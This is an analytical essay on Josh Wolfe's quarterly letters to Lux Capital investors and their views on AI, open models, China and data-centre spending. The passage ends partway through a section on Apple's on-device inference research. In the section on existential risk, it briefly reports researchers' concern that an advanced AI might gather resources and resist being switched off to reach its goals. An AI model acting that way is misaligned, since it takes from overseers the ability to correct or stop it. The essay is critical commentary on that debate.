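# Josh Wolfe's quarterly letters to Lux Capital's investors and what they say about AI

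## What the letters are and how they reach the public

Josh Wolfe signs the letter that Lux Capital sends its investors every quarter. Lux is an American venture capital firm that invests in young companies working on science, defence, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Wolfe, who sits on the board of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, founded the firm with Peter Hébert and Robert Paull in 2000, as the dot-com boom was collapsing. They wanted $100 million for their first institutional fund and closed it at $92.1 million, as Wolfe recalled in Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025). By 2025 the firm had 44 staff in New York and Silicon Valley, and it now manages about $7 billion. In January 2026 it announced a ninth fund of $1.5 billion, its biggest according to Bloomberg Law's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). Its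 AI holdings include Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download, the coding company Cognition, the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI and the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

### Why a venture firm writes to its investors

Most venture funds are limited partnerships. Their investors, called limited partners (LPs), are institutions such as endowments and pension funds. LPs commit a sum of money, and the firm, as general partner, draws on it over several years to buy stakes in companies. The firm picks the companies, charges a yearly fee and keeps a share of any profit. LPs have no vote on the picks, cannot easily withdraw and often wait years for a return. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2025 Report*, Wolfe put the median time a fund holds a company at just under seven years. LPs therefore depend on the firm to tell them how their money is doing, and fund agreements generally require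 regular reports, most often quarterly.

A long essay on markets and geopolitics goes well beyond that duty. Lux writes one because the same LPs will soon have to decide whether to invest in its next fund. The firm raises a fund every two or three years, Wolfe said in *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*, an episode of Lux Capital's own podcast. The cover of Lux Capital's *Quarterly Letter Q3 2021* (2021) acknowledges both purposes, since it allowed recipients to use the letter only for "monitoring or assessing" their "existing or potential investments" with the firm.

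In the Q4 2025 letter, Wolfe reported that Lux had paid out money from the sale of four companies. He also wrote that Lux had raised its new fund in three months, while the average firm needs nearly two years. He said that small venture funds were disappearing and that the survivors, "including Lux", would have less competition and better pricing power.

A pessimistic letter can also promote the firm. In the autumn of 2021 Lux warned its investors of "an excess of excesses". Startups had raised nearly $160 billion in one quarter, and the number of private companies worth $1 billion or more had grown from under 40 to over 800 in about ten years. The warning was sensible, since technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell hard in 2022. But the remedy Lux offered was its own speciality. It wrote that the only reliable bargains left were companies that did not exist until Lux and its network of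 scientists created them.

The same caution applies to AI, where Wolfe has a financial interest in much of what he praises. In the Q3 2025 letter, he passed on insights from the firm's AI conference, drawing on speakers from seven companies. Five of those companies (Sakana, Runway, Cognition, Physical Intelligence and Together) are listed as Lux investments in the biography Lux Capital prints at the foot of the letter. He is open about these ties, and usually calls a portfolio company, meaning one in which Lux holds a stake, a "Lux family" company. But a reader cannot tell from the praise alone whether Wolfe's view led to the investment or resulted from it, so remarks that cut against the firm's interest are better evidence of what he thinks. Lux has several billion dollars invested in aerospace and defence, yet Wolfe wrote in the Q4 2025 letter that investors would fund too many defence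 companies and that most would fail, though he clearly did not expect Lux's to be among them.

### From confidential report to public post

Lux marked the Q3 2021 letter "strictly confidential" and forbade recipients to share it, but a copy is on the website of Capital Allocators, a podcast about institutional investing. Wolfe discussed his wary view of the venture market, which was also the letter's subject, in the podcast's episode *Caution and Innovation at Lux Capital*. That makes it more likely that he supplied the letter than that someone leaked it.

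On 1 March 2023 Fortune published the whole Q4 2022 letter alongside an article, *Read the letter Lux Capital sent to its investors* (Sraders, 2023). Lux then began posting the letters on its own site. The earliest there appears to be *Lux Q2 2023 Report* (Lux Capital, 2023), and the firm has posted one every quarter since. Late that year, in Lux Capital's *Techno-Pragmatism*, podcast host Danny Crichton introduced a letter that "we just published to our limited partners", treating it as both a publication and a private letter. A Lux newsletter, *Lux LP Letter (Q2 of 2024)* (Wolfe, 2024), carried the opening and close of that quarter's letter and directed readers to a highlighted PDF on Google Drive or the full text on Twitter.

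The dates below come from three successive versions of the news listings on Lux Capital's website, one for 2023 and early 2024, another for the letters up to Q2 2025, and a third for the later ones.

| Letter | Posted | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 4 December 2023 | 65 |
| Q4 2023 | 21 February 2024 | 52 |
| Q1 2024 | 19 May 2024 | 49 |
| Q2 2024 | 25 August 2024 | 56 |
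| Q3 2024 | 23 November 2024 | 54 |
| Q4 2024 | 13 February 2025 | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 18 May 2025 | 48 |
| Q2 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 51 |
| Q3 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 51 |
| Q4 2025 | 21 February 2026 | 52 |
| Q1 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 51 |

The lag between the end of a quarter and the posting of its letter matters for anyone checking Wolfe's predictions, because he writes about events up to the time of posting. Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2024 Report* (2025) opens with two events from January 2025: the market crash that followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Forecasts in that letter therefore date from February 2025, when it was posted, rather than from the fourth quarter of 2024.

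LPs may well receive more information than the public does. The Q3 2025 and Q1 2026 letters on the website include fund sizes, sales of companies and the total money paid out, but no rate of return for any fund.

### The usual form, and some vocabulary

Wolfe builds most letters on one metaphor, which he applies to everything he discusses. *Lux Q3 2023 Report* (2023) uses Plato's light and darkness, and *Lux Q3 2024 Report* (2024) uses four Titans of Greek myth. *Lux Q1 2025 Report* (2025) is about partnership, and *Lux Q2 2025 Report* (2025) is about friction, the point at which big ideas run into biology, energy or thermodynamics. The Q4 2025 letter is about "concentration", which Wolfe applies in turn to share prices, venture capital, military power and personal wealth.

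Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026) shows how widely Wolfe applies a single metaphor. The metaphor is entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall apart, and he uses it to argue that destroying things is faster and cheaper than building them. He starts with missiles and the cost of shooting them down, then moves to shipbuilding and to fertiliser supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. He then turns to AI, contrasting the electricity a data centre uses with the 20 watts of a human brain. The stock market and the venture industry follow, and near the end he gives a long list of Lux companies, also grouped under entropy. Nearly every letter covers markets, technology, geopolitics and the portfolio, though the order changes.

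The letters are full of alliteration (early backers were "perspicacious partners who perceived precocious pioneers") and house mottoes. One motto, "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure", appears in the letters for Q3 2021, Q4 2025 and Q1 2026, and also describes how Wolfe forecasts. In the Q3 2021 letter, Lux imagined two versions of 2022, one with peace treaties and 50% returns, the other with stock-exchange hacks and most shares down 40%, and then predicted something in between. Such forecasts are useful for preparing a company but nearly impossible to mark right or wrong. Wolfe also makes predictions that can be checked because they commit to a direction.

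The passages on AI use some terms without defining them. Training produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both happen mostly on GPUs, chips that come largely from Nvidia. A GPU needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory mounted beside it, to keep it supplied with data. Flash memory, which stores files on phones and laptops, is slower and cheaper. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, that build and run the largest data centres. Their spending on buildings, chips and power supply is capital expenditure, or capex.

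A closed model is available only through its developer's service, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. Wolfe usually calls open-weight models "open source". Verification means checking whether an AI system's output is correct, and Wolfe treats its difficulty as a limit on progress. Riskgaming is Lux's programme of role-played scenarios about technology, security and policy, and the firm's podcast and newsletter share the name.

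### Who has taken notice

The most substantial press story about any of the letters is still Fortune's from March 2023, which was about the venture industry. The Lux team predicted "crushing consolidation". Investors counted some $300 billion of "dry powder", money promised to funds but not yet invested, and Lux argued that much of it was already earmarked. It expected small funds to close or merge, and very large ones to struggle with investments they had made at record prices. But it thought funds that invested in 2023 and 2024 might prove the best in nearly a generation. Hébert, who had an interest in attracting investors, told Fortune that "this is absolutely the time you want to be an investor". The letter also touched on AI, which the story mentioned only once, in describing what sort of firm Lux is.

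The venture industry consolidated roughly as Lux had predicted. Wolfe wrote in the Q4 2025 letter that the number of active venture firms had dropped from about 8,000 in 2021 to 6,000 in 2025. Fortune does not seem to have covered the letters again. In August 2026, the 2023 article was the only one about a letter on the magazine's topic page for the firm, *Lux Capital*, but that page is incomplete and omits at least two later interviews with Wolfe.

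A different Lux letter drew attention more quickly. In early 2026 the firm wrote to the founders of its portfolio companies to warn them that the economy looked fragile, and then published the letter. Katie Roof covered it in *Lux Capital's Big Warning* for The Information, a technology news site, and read it as a sign that startups were in worse shape than AI valuations implied. Walker, who runs research at Carta, a firm that gathers data on private companies, discussed it in *Lux Capital Warns Portfolio Founders of Macro Fragility* (2026). He called its recommendations "sage advice", including testing a company's finances against a 50% shortfall in revenue and getting promises of computing capacity in writing. He was less convinced by the forecast and thought the economy might just "muddle through". His post is one of the few independent assessments of any Lux letter, though it covers a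 letter to founders rather than one to LPs.

Reporters cover investor letters when they contain figures. In August 2026, *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered a letter from another New York venture firm because it showed that one fund had grown to about $3.7 billion on stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX. Lux's public letters contain few such figures, which may be part of why they rarely make news.

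Wolfe's frequent press appearances can be mistaken for coverage of the letters. On 31 January 2025 Bloomberg reported his call for more investment to counter DeepSeek, two weeks before the letter that opens with the same company. Barron's and Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast both ran interviews with him in September 2025, and the podcast was about AI and Silicon Valley's social contract. Lux lists all of these on its website as news, separately from the letters. *Lux’s Josh Wolfe on launching Lux Labs and making science fiction reality* (Garfinkle, 2024) was also about something other than the letters, the firm's programme for starting companies from scratch.

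Ideas from the letters sometimes reach the public through press articles that do not mention the letters. In the letter for Q1 2026, Wolfe imagined the death of the investor Warren Buffett coinciding with a 10–15% fall in the Nasdaq and a revival of value investing. He also warned that a fertiliser shortage could bring hunger, migration and political violence. Five weeks later he described both scenarios to Fortune in *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe’s limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions* (Garfinkle, 2026), which does not mention the letter. In the article, Wolfe gave odds of about 10% to the fertiliser scenario, which now ended with a far-right strongman in Europe; the letter had given no probability.

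There is little independent discussion of what the letters say about AI, and no newspaper or trade publication appears to have devoted an article to those passages. Most of the commentary comes from Lux. Wolfe published a thread of 17 posts on 23 November 2024, the day the Q3 2024 letter went up. Crichton has interviewed him about at least four of the letters. Lux Capital's *Riskgaming* lists one of these interviews, on maintenance, and MyPodcastData lists a 33-minute conversation, dated 27 September 2024, about the Q2 2024 letter. The interviews are friendly conversations between colleagues, so they help explain what Wolfe meant but do little to test his claims.

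There seem to be no public figures for how many people read the letters. Professional investors can find them, since Buyside Digest's *Key Person*, an archive of fund letters, lists eight, from Q4 2023 to Q4 2025 with one gap. The closest thing to a reader's review is a tweet that Crichton described in the podcast on the letter about the Titans. Someone had written that everything in the letter was great once ChatGPT had removed the Greek gods, the Roman myths and the history. Crichton found that funny but peculiar. Wolfe answered that everyone now wants "the quick sugar hit", and that old stories are a guide to a future that is always uncertain.

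## The letters for 2022 and 2023: open models, realism and China

### 2022 and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the public parts of Lux's letters for that year contain very little about AI. Wolfe posted only excerpts from the Q1 letter on Twitter. According to *Multiple Valuations Syndrome* (2022), the Lux Capital newsletter that announced the excerpts, Lux could not release the rest for confidentiality reasons, and the letter was about falling markets and how founders should respond.

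Lux released the Q2 letter in full that August. Its best-known passage, reprinted in Hopkins's *Josh Wolfe* (2022), is probably the one on how prices go wrong when every investor follows the same strategy. The letter discusses AI under a theme that Wolfe called "extensionalism". Lux Capital's *Atomistic Literacy* (2022) explains this as people increasingly extending their senses and thinking through machines. Wolfe wrote that Lux had backed companies whose software recognises objects in images, and others that "rapidly generate videos, images, and even more complex language". Insider Monkey's *Is Recursion Pharmaceuticals (RXRX) a Worthy Investment?* (2022) quotes that sentence in a stock-picking article mainly about a drug company that Lux also mentioned. Lux had therefore invested in generative AI before ChatGPT, though the letter mentions it in only one clause.

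The Q3 2022 letter does not seem to be public. Fortune published the Q4 letter, which was written after ChatGPT came out, but the passages Sraders quoted from it are about markets and venture funds. Wolfe did discuss ChatGPT in a podcast about that letter, recorded in March (Crichton, 2023, *Chatphishing, veracity and “two years of chaos and a reset”*). He expected a flood of personalised sales messages and fake phone calls, which he called "chatphishing", and thought that bots would be negotiating with other bots within a few years. He said that truth becomes the scarce good once anyone can fake anything. He also feared that modern Luddites would attack data centres. It isn't clear whether any of these remarks were in the letter.

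In the same podcast he said that the AI researchers he met cared far more about designing proteins and drugs than about the next chatbot. Lux invests heavily in biotechnology, so these researchers were not a representative sample.

The Q1 2023 letter also appears to be missing from the public record. Its theme was "futureforming", which Lux Capital's *Forecasting Futureforming* defines as turning a foreboding future into one of freedom and progress. The same newsletter announced a new $1.15 billion fund. In April, Sraders (2023) reported in *Lux Capital has a new $1.15 billion war chest* that Wolfe was looking for promising AI start-ups. That interest appears in the public letters by the middle of the year.

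### Four futures, and prices in hours of work

Lux Capital's Q2 2023 letter opens with a series of questions, including whether AI will prove to be another hype cycle, strengthen the big technology companies, bring in upstarts to replace them, or become "a runaway existential threat to us all". Wolfe doesn't pick one, and he doesn't have to, because several of these could happen together. The dot-com bubble burst, for example, but Amazon survived and became a giant.

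What he offers instead is a general reason for optimism, a measure called time-price. He takes it from Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who built on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Paul Romer. The time-price of a thing is the number of hours someone must work to buy it:

time-price = price ÷ hourly wage

Wolfe's example is bananas. At 50 cents a pound, someone earning $10 an hour works 3 minutes to buy a pound. If the price rises to 60 cents and the wage to $18, the same pound takes 2 minutes of work. Its time-price has fallen 33%, even though its price in money has risen 20%. Time-prices fall whenever wages grow faster than prices, and Wolfe attributes that to new knowledge, which lets people produce more with less.

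He does this for more than a dozen goods. The average worker had to work 204 hours to buy an air conditioner in 1952 and 5.5 hours in 2019. His starting point for computing is the slide rule that Buzz Aldrin carried to the Moon in 1969, which cost about three hours' pay and could do perhaps one calculation a second. By 2020, he says, three hours' pay bought 1.4 trillion calculations a second on an iPhone. He calls this a doubling every 20 months, though his figures work out to one about every 15 months.

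Wolfe then applies the idea to Lux's companies. He writes that Hugging Face is reducing "the time-price of intelligence" by giving away models and datasets that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept private. He says Runway, which makes AI video tools, is doing the same for "creativity", because small teams can now afford effects that once required a film studio's budget. He also says Anduril, the defence company, is reducing the time-price of national security.

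By this point the measure no longer measures anything. Bananas are priced by the pound, but Wolfe gives no unit of intelligence or creativity, no price and no number of hours. The claim about Runway may well be true, and it would be easy to check if he had priced something narrower, such as a minute of finished visual effects.

Another problem matters more for AI than for air conditioners. Wolfe divides prices by average wages, so a fall in some people's pay would not show up in his figures. If AI makes illustration cheap and halves what illustrators earn, everything whose price stays the same will cost an illustrator twice as many hours of work. Wolfe also writes that people can now get "well-sourced answers" from chatbots. That overstated their reliability in 2023, when chatbots often made up references, and it fits poorly with his warning a few months earlier that truth was becoming scarce.

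### Testimony on China

Wolfe's views on China are closely tied to Lux's investments. He ended the Q4 2022 letter by suggesting that investors might learn more from Xi Jinping than from Warren Buffett. He explained to Crichton that China had spent years letting internet, payments and education companies grow, and investors elsewhere had made fortunes in the same fields. Xi had since turned to semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace and defence. Wolfe expected competition with China to pull American money into those fields too, which would suit Lux because it already invested in them.

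On 26 July 2023 Wolfe testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Lux Capital printed his written testimony as an appendix to the Q2 letter. He asked Congress to fund basic science steadily over long periods, arguing that annual budget fights and short grants push researchers away from hard questions. He also asked it to give more visas to exceptional scientists and entrepreneurs, including Chinese ones, and so speed up China's "brain drain". Finally, he asked it to protect American universities and companies from hacking, from recruitment schemes with political conditions, and from Beijing's intimidation of its critics abroad.

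Wolfe mentions AI mostly in passing, when describing companies such as Anduril and Primer, whose software helps intelligence analysts. He presents Hugging Face as an investment in free expression. He doesn't ask for AI laws or controls on chips. The policies he does ask for would all help Lux, whose companies commercialise publicly funded research and employ many immigrants, though many people with nothing to gain want the same policies.

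The body of the letter also argues for what Wolfe calls technological sovereignty. He wants Lux's companies to depend less on sole suppliers and on supply chains that a hostile government could restrict. His example is China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and defence manufacturers use. He describes the restrictions as retaliation for American limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Wolfe presents this as a summary of his testimony, but the written testimony doesn't mention the metals. The example is still a good one, because it shows that a country can respond to limits on finished chips by restricting raw materials.

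Wolfe also writes that exporting American technology means exporting American values, and that importing foreign technology means importing foreign values. This partly reconciles his nationalism with his support for open models, since an American model downloaded around the world would spread American values. But he also complains that Chinese hackers steal American discoveries, and releasing a model's weights makes a discovery freely available to everyone, including China. He never addresses this tension. His principle became even harder to reconcile with support for open models in January 2025, when a strong and widely downloaded open model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

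### The case for open systems

Lux Capital's Q3 2023 letter contains the fullest argument about AI of these two years. Wolfe begins by rejecting two visions of the future. One is apocalypse, by which he means war, strongmen and ruined cities rather than runaway machines. The other is a utopia in which technology fixes everything. He writes that we won't cure every disease, live forever or have endless free time.

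He proposes realism in their place, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. Technology left entirely to itself does not produce progress. Progress also needs restraint, in the form of criticism and the correction of errors.
2. People can correct errors only in open systems, where they are free to examine a claim and dispute it. Science and investigative journalism are his examples.
3. Open systems therefore tend towards truth, while closed and centralised ones tend towards authoritarian control.
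4. AI is no exception. Hugging Face lets researchers all over the world correct the "weights and biases" of models, meaning the numbers that training produces.

In the Q4 2022 letter, Wolfe had already written that open cultures improve through "conjecture and criticism", referring to free speech. Crichton objected, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that nobody ever changes their mind. Wolfe agreed that people often hold beliefs to fit in with their friends, but he still thought that bad ideas lose in the end if others are free to attack them.

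The Q3 2023 letter contains some evidence against that. Wolfe complains that social media feeds show people the worst of humanity, and that propagandists can publish more falsehoods than anyone has time to rebut. He adds that generative AI will make it harder to tell what is real. Yet social media is about as open to dispute as a system can be. His advice to put the phone down and go for a walk is sensible, but it doesn't correct errors.

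The step from science to AI models is even weaker. When scientists correct a mistake in a theory, the correction replaces the mistake. A researcher who finds a fault in a downloaded model can retrain a copy, but the faulty original stays in circulation, and someone else can retrain another copy to make it worse. Open weights let outsiders study a model much more closely than they could through a company's website, which helps them find errors. But fixing those errors everywhere is easier for the owner of a closed model, who can change it for all its users at once.

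Wolfe's realism can also be compared with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the much larger venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen published it in October 2023, seven weeks before Lux posted the letter, but Wolfe doesn't name him in the letter. Crichton, not Wolfe, brought up the manifesto in the podcast about the letter, saying it had popularised "effective accelerationism", a movement for developing technology as fast as possible.

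The two investors differ on how much technology can do. Andreessen, who denies being a utopian, wants to drive intelligence and energy towards infinity, while Wolfe lists abundant energy among the things we won't get. They are much closer on policy. Wolfe said on Lux Capital's podcast that he did not want governments to regulate AI and that companies should regulate themselves. The restraint he calls for in the letter comes from critics and competitors, not from AI safety rules.

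### Existential risk and weights that nobody can recall

The letters for 2023 barely mention the fear that AI might escape human control. Wolfe discussed it in the podcast, recorded just after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said he was "currently" in the camp of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. That camp argues that machines, unlike people, have no desire to dominate others unless someone programs it into them.

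Wolfe's argument answers only the fear that AI would crave power. Many researchers who fear advanced AI think that a system without any such craving might still gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. They also doubt that developers can choose a system's goals as exactly as Wolfe assumes. He did not discuss either point.

The danger he took seriously was "denial", in which someone who has come to rely on a single AI system asks it to do something and it refuses. His remedy was competition. If ChatGPT refuses, the user can try Anthropic's model, and then Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. But all three were closed models when he said this, so the example supports having several suppliers but doesn't show that anyone needs to release weights. Sometimes the refusal is also right, and a person who wants help with a weapon can switch systems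 just as easily.

The main objection to open models is that once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot get them back, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. Crichton raised a version of this objection, asking what would stop someone from downloading the design of Ebola and printing the virus at home. Wolfe replied that such an attack was very unlikely, though it would be terrible, and that the knowledge needed to make a virus also helps people make the vaccine. Scientists had designed a COVID vaccine within weeks or even days. He added that holding AI back out of caution would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented through research on cancer and Alzheimer's.

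The reply has some force, since defenders get the same tools as attackers and far outnumber them. But as Wolfe said, distributing the COVID vaccine took much longer than designing it, and the Ebola vaccine took about five years. He also wrote in the Q2 2023 letter that building is slow and destruction quick, which became the central point of a 2026 letter. If he is right, attackers have a head start. His argument about cancer research supports AI in general, since scientists can also do that research with closed models.

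Wolfe's own principle also supports the objection. He values open systems because they let people correct mistakes, but releasing the weights of a dangerous model is a mistake that no one can correct. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The benefits of outside scrutiny could easily outweigh the harm if the model is weak. But Wolfe gives no good reason to expect that the cure would come in time if a model could really help an amateur make a pathogen.

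### Maintenance, spin-outs and the transformer

In Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2023 Report*, posted in February 2024, Wolfe applied his realism to investment advice. He wrote that venture investors were putting too much money into ideas more than ten years away and too little into maintaining what already exists. A venture fund lasts about ten years, so a technology that needs 15 or 20 will probably pay off too late. Over the next decade, he argued, the world needs more nuclear fission rather than fusion, and more chip production rather than quantum computers. The advice is slightly surprising because Lux's website lists the quantum-computing business Rigetti among the firm's investments.

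AI fits this thesis as a maintenance tool. The US Army uses it with sensors on Apache and Black Hawk helicopters to predict which parts will fail. Software also needs constant repair, and Wolfe pointed out that nearly half the banking system still runs on COBOL, a programming language about 60 years old. He was wary of the money rushing into AI, and noted that generalist venture firms were rebranding themselves as "AI investors". He returned to maintenance in the *Lux Q1 2024 Report*.

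Wolfe also worried about the stock market. The ten largest companies made up a bigger share of the S&P 500 index than at any time since the 1970s, and investors were counting on AI to justify that share. Microsoft had gained about $1 trillion in value in the year it committed $10 billion to OpenAI. If the big technology companies' shares fell, Wolfe expected more of their AI research groups to leave and set up on their own, by choice or because of cost cuts. Lux had already helped two groups do this: Osmo, which came out of Google and works on giving computers a sense of smell, and Evolutionary Scale, a former Meta team that builds AI models for biology.

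This forecast was conditional, and its condition was not met, because those companies' shares rose strongly in 2024. Some of the most prominent AI teams moved in the opposite direction that year, from start-ups to large companies. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI in August.

Wolfe also wrote that many of the 500,000 or more open models on Hugging Face were "fast approaching" proprietary models or had already beaten them "in specific tasks". That qualification is important because a small model trained for one job can beat a large general one at that job and be far behind it at everything else. Wolfe names no tasks and gives no scores, so readers can learn little from his claim about how the best open models compared with the best closed ones.

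Wolfe makes an important error in his history of the technology when he writes that Hugging Face's research team "open-sourced the Transformer technology", the design behind all the large language models of the time. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a freely available paper, "Attention Is All You Need", and released their code with it. Hugging Face made a major contribution later with Transformers, a free software library that made such models much easier to use, but the technology was already open. Wolfe mentions the paper further on because Llion Jones, who co-wrote it, had since co-founded Sakana AI, another Lux company. He leaves out that Jones wrote it at Google, one of the companies whose "walled gardens" he had criticised two letters earlier.

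## The letters for 2024: warnings about the AI building boom

Wolfe's doubts about the money going into AI took up only a few lines of the letter for the end of 2023. By November 2024 he was giving them their own section, with figures for chips, steel and electricity.

### The first half of the year

Wolfe based Lux Capital's Q1 2024 letter on Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, an AI researcher, noticed in the 1980s that the skills people use without thinking are the hardest to give a machine, while tasks people find difficult are often easier. Wolfe wrote that AI can read thousands of pages of legal text in seconds, but no robot can walk through a garden and pick a dandelion. He said Lux funded Physical Intelligence because very few AI models for robots existed. He was sceptical of humanoid robots, arguing that nobody designing a car today would give it feet.

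He then applied the paradox to regulation. He argued that innovation looks hard but happens readily when talented people have money and freedom. Leaving those people alone looks easy, but he said governments in America, Britain and the European Union had failed to do so. He added that established companies can handle the paperwork far more easily than start-ups, which Lux funds.

Wolfe also dismissed fears of a "singularity", the idea that AI could set off runaway change. He wrote that models extrapolate from the past, while the future comes from new combinations that nobody can foresee. This argument is odd because the same letter describes every invention as a recombination of older ones, and a trained model might be good at recombining what it has learned. He also can't rule out a dangerous outcome if nobody can foresee the future.

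The published opening and close of the Q2 letter contain little about AI, though Wolfe listed fears of "automation wiping out breadwinners" among the causes of what he called the era's "anxious anger".

### The Menoetius Moment

In Lux Capital's Q3 2024 letter, Wolfe wrote that AI was "hitting its Menoetius Moment", when the ignorance of "too many reckless prophets" would finally be exposed. In Greek myth, Zeus strikes down the Titan Menoetius with a thunderbolt for his arrogance. Wolfe set no date and didn't say how the ignorance would be exposed.

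He was more specific on Lux Capital's podcast, where he predicted a glut of data centres and "massive failures". Each company was acting rationally, he said, but together they would build too much, and the gains would go to consumers rather than investors. His main precedent was the fibre-optic boom of 25 years earlier. Global Crossing laid cables around the world and went bankrupt, and buyers of distressed assets got the networks for cents on the dollar. He also cited colocation companies, which rent out space for other companies' servers, and said many of them went bankrupt too. But the one he named, Equinix, survived and became one of the world's largest data-centre operators.

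Many investors were already worried. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, listed warnings from Sequoia, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Elliott Management in the months before. CSET's *Worth Knowing* (2024), a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre, reported that shares in Google, Microsoft and Amazon each fell more than 10% between 10 July and 5 August, and Nvidia's fell more than a quarter. Google still planned to invest over $24 billion in AI infrastructure in the second half of the year.

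About two months after the letter, DeepSeek's R1 set off a crash in AI shares. But the crash didn't bring the reckoning Wolfe had described, because the large technology companies went on to spend far more.

### Chips, megawatts and gas

Wolfe's warning stood out for its attention to physical limits. He wrote that the largest AI clusters used around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and drew roughly 100 megawatts. The next year's clusters would have 300,000 to 500,000 chips and need nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a small city. Meta's new $1 billion site in Arizona would take 12,000 tons of steel. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet had spent a combined total of over $370 billion on infrastructure in five years, which averaged about $74 billion a year. At their latest quarterly pace, they would spend more than $140 billion a year.

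Wolfe's power forecast reflects higher power use per chip as well as his chip forecast. His figures work out at one kilowatt per chip for 2024 and two to three for 2025. Part of that increase is real, because Nvidia's next generation of chips drew up to 1,200 watts each, against 700 for the H100. The rest is mainly because his 2024 figure was too low, since an H100 needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts when its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included.

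He also set out how the main shortage had moved:

| Year | What held back AI clusters, according to Wolfe | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging and high-bandwidth memory | The packaging joins a GPU to its high-bandwidth memory |
| 2024 | H100s and networking equipment | GPUs training one model must keep exchanging results, and the equipment could coordinate only about 100,000 of them |
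| 2025 onwards | Electricity | Few places in America can supply a gigawatt to one site |

The first two rows overlap, since the shortage of packaging and memory was a large part of why H100s were scarce. Wolfe was right about electricity. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. He was explaining that Microsoft did not have a glut of computing capacity, so his remark supports Wolfe's forecast about power but counts against Wolfe's forecast of overbuilding, at least up to that point.

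The cluster forecast was roughly right but a little early. In early 2025, xAI had about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis. By that October, Amazon was running nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, though these are less powerful than H100s. No AI site appears to have drawn a gigawatt before 2026.

Wolfe preferred to power AI data centers with natural gas from the Permian Basin in Texas, even though he has long championed nuclear energy, which he calls "elemental energy". He pointed out that xAI had already brought in mobile gas generators to add 35 megawatts in Memphis, where the grid could not supply enough power. Other developers followed, including OpenAI, whose first Stargate site, at Abilene in west Texas, has its own gas plant. Wolfe did not mention the difficulty of getting turbines, for which buyers were soon waiting years, or the pollution, to which Memphis residents objected.

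### Eight GPUs against 75,000

Wolfe expected the lasting advantage to go to companies that "do more with less", as it had when personal computers overtook mainframes. One of his examples was Together AI, a cloud service for building and running AI models. He wrote that distributed computing like Together's could remove the need for huge single clusters, and that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue faster than almost any other in Lux's history. Lux was Together's largest shareholder, according to the Q1 letter. The revenue is evidence that customers want cheaper computing, but not that anyone can train a leading model without a large cluster. Together's customers still rent GPUs in data centres.

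His more striking example was Sakana AI, whose $30 million founding round Lux had led. He wrote that one large developer had needed 75,000 GPUs to train its latest model, while Sakana's approach "required just eight GPUs to achieve impressive results". He didn't name the developer or say what the results were. On the podcast he said that Sakana's latest model "was trained on eight GPUs".

The most likely match is *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which Akiba, Shing and colleagues published in March 2024. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they combined the parameters of one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at maths in English. All three descended from the same base model by the French company Mistral. A search algorithm tried 1,000 ways of weighting the three, scored each on 1,069 translated problems and kept the best.

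The merged model scored 52.0% on 250 separate test problems, while the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. Three models ten times its size scored 18% or less. The search mattered, because standard merging recipes without it reached 35.2% at best. Further training of the original models on the same problems reached at most 43.2%. GPT-4 scored higher than the merged model, at 78.8%.

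But Sakana AI's web page on the method describes merged models as working "without any additional training". The compute-intensive training had happened earlier, at other organisations. Akiba and colleagues estimate that adapting the base model to Japanese could by itself have taken more than 10,000 GPU hours, or over seven weeks on eight GPUs, not counting Mistral's original training run.

Wolfe was therefore comparing the cost of building a model with the cost of adapting three models that others had built. Sakana's result shows that researchers with little money can get much more out of existing open-weight models, which supports his older argument for openness. It gives no reason to think the developer with 75,000 GPUs could have built its own model with eight.

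Later research hasn't closed that gap. In Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, researchers evolved a working system from random networks, but it only recognised handwritten digits. For language models, they again merged existing ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats the problem as a search for the best way to combine existing models.

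### Apple and the memory in a laptop

Wolfe's other alternative to giant data centres was running models on people's own devices. He noted that Apple was not joining the spending race and had "quietly published research" on running language models with limited memory. He didn't name the paper, but on the podcast he said it was about 11 months old, which fits *LLM in a flash*, by Apple researchers Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023).

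A computer normally loads a whole model into its working memory, or DRAM, before running it. A model with 7 billion parameters needs over 14 gigabytes, more than most phones have. Flash memory holds at least ten times as much, but reading the entire model from it for every token (a word or piece of a word) would take seconds.

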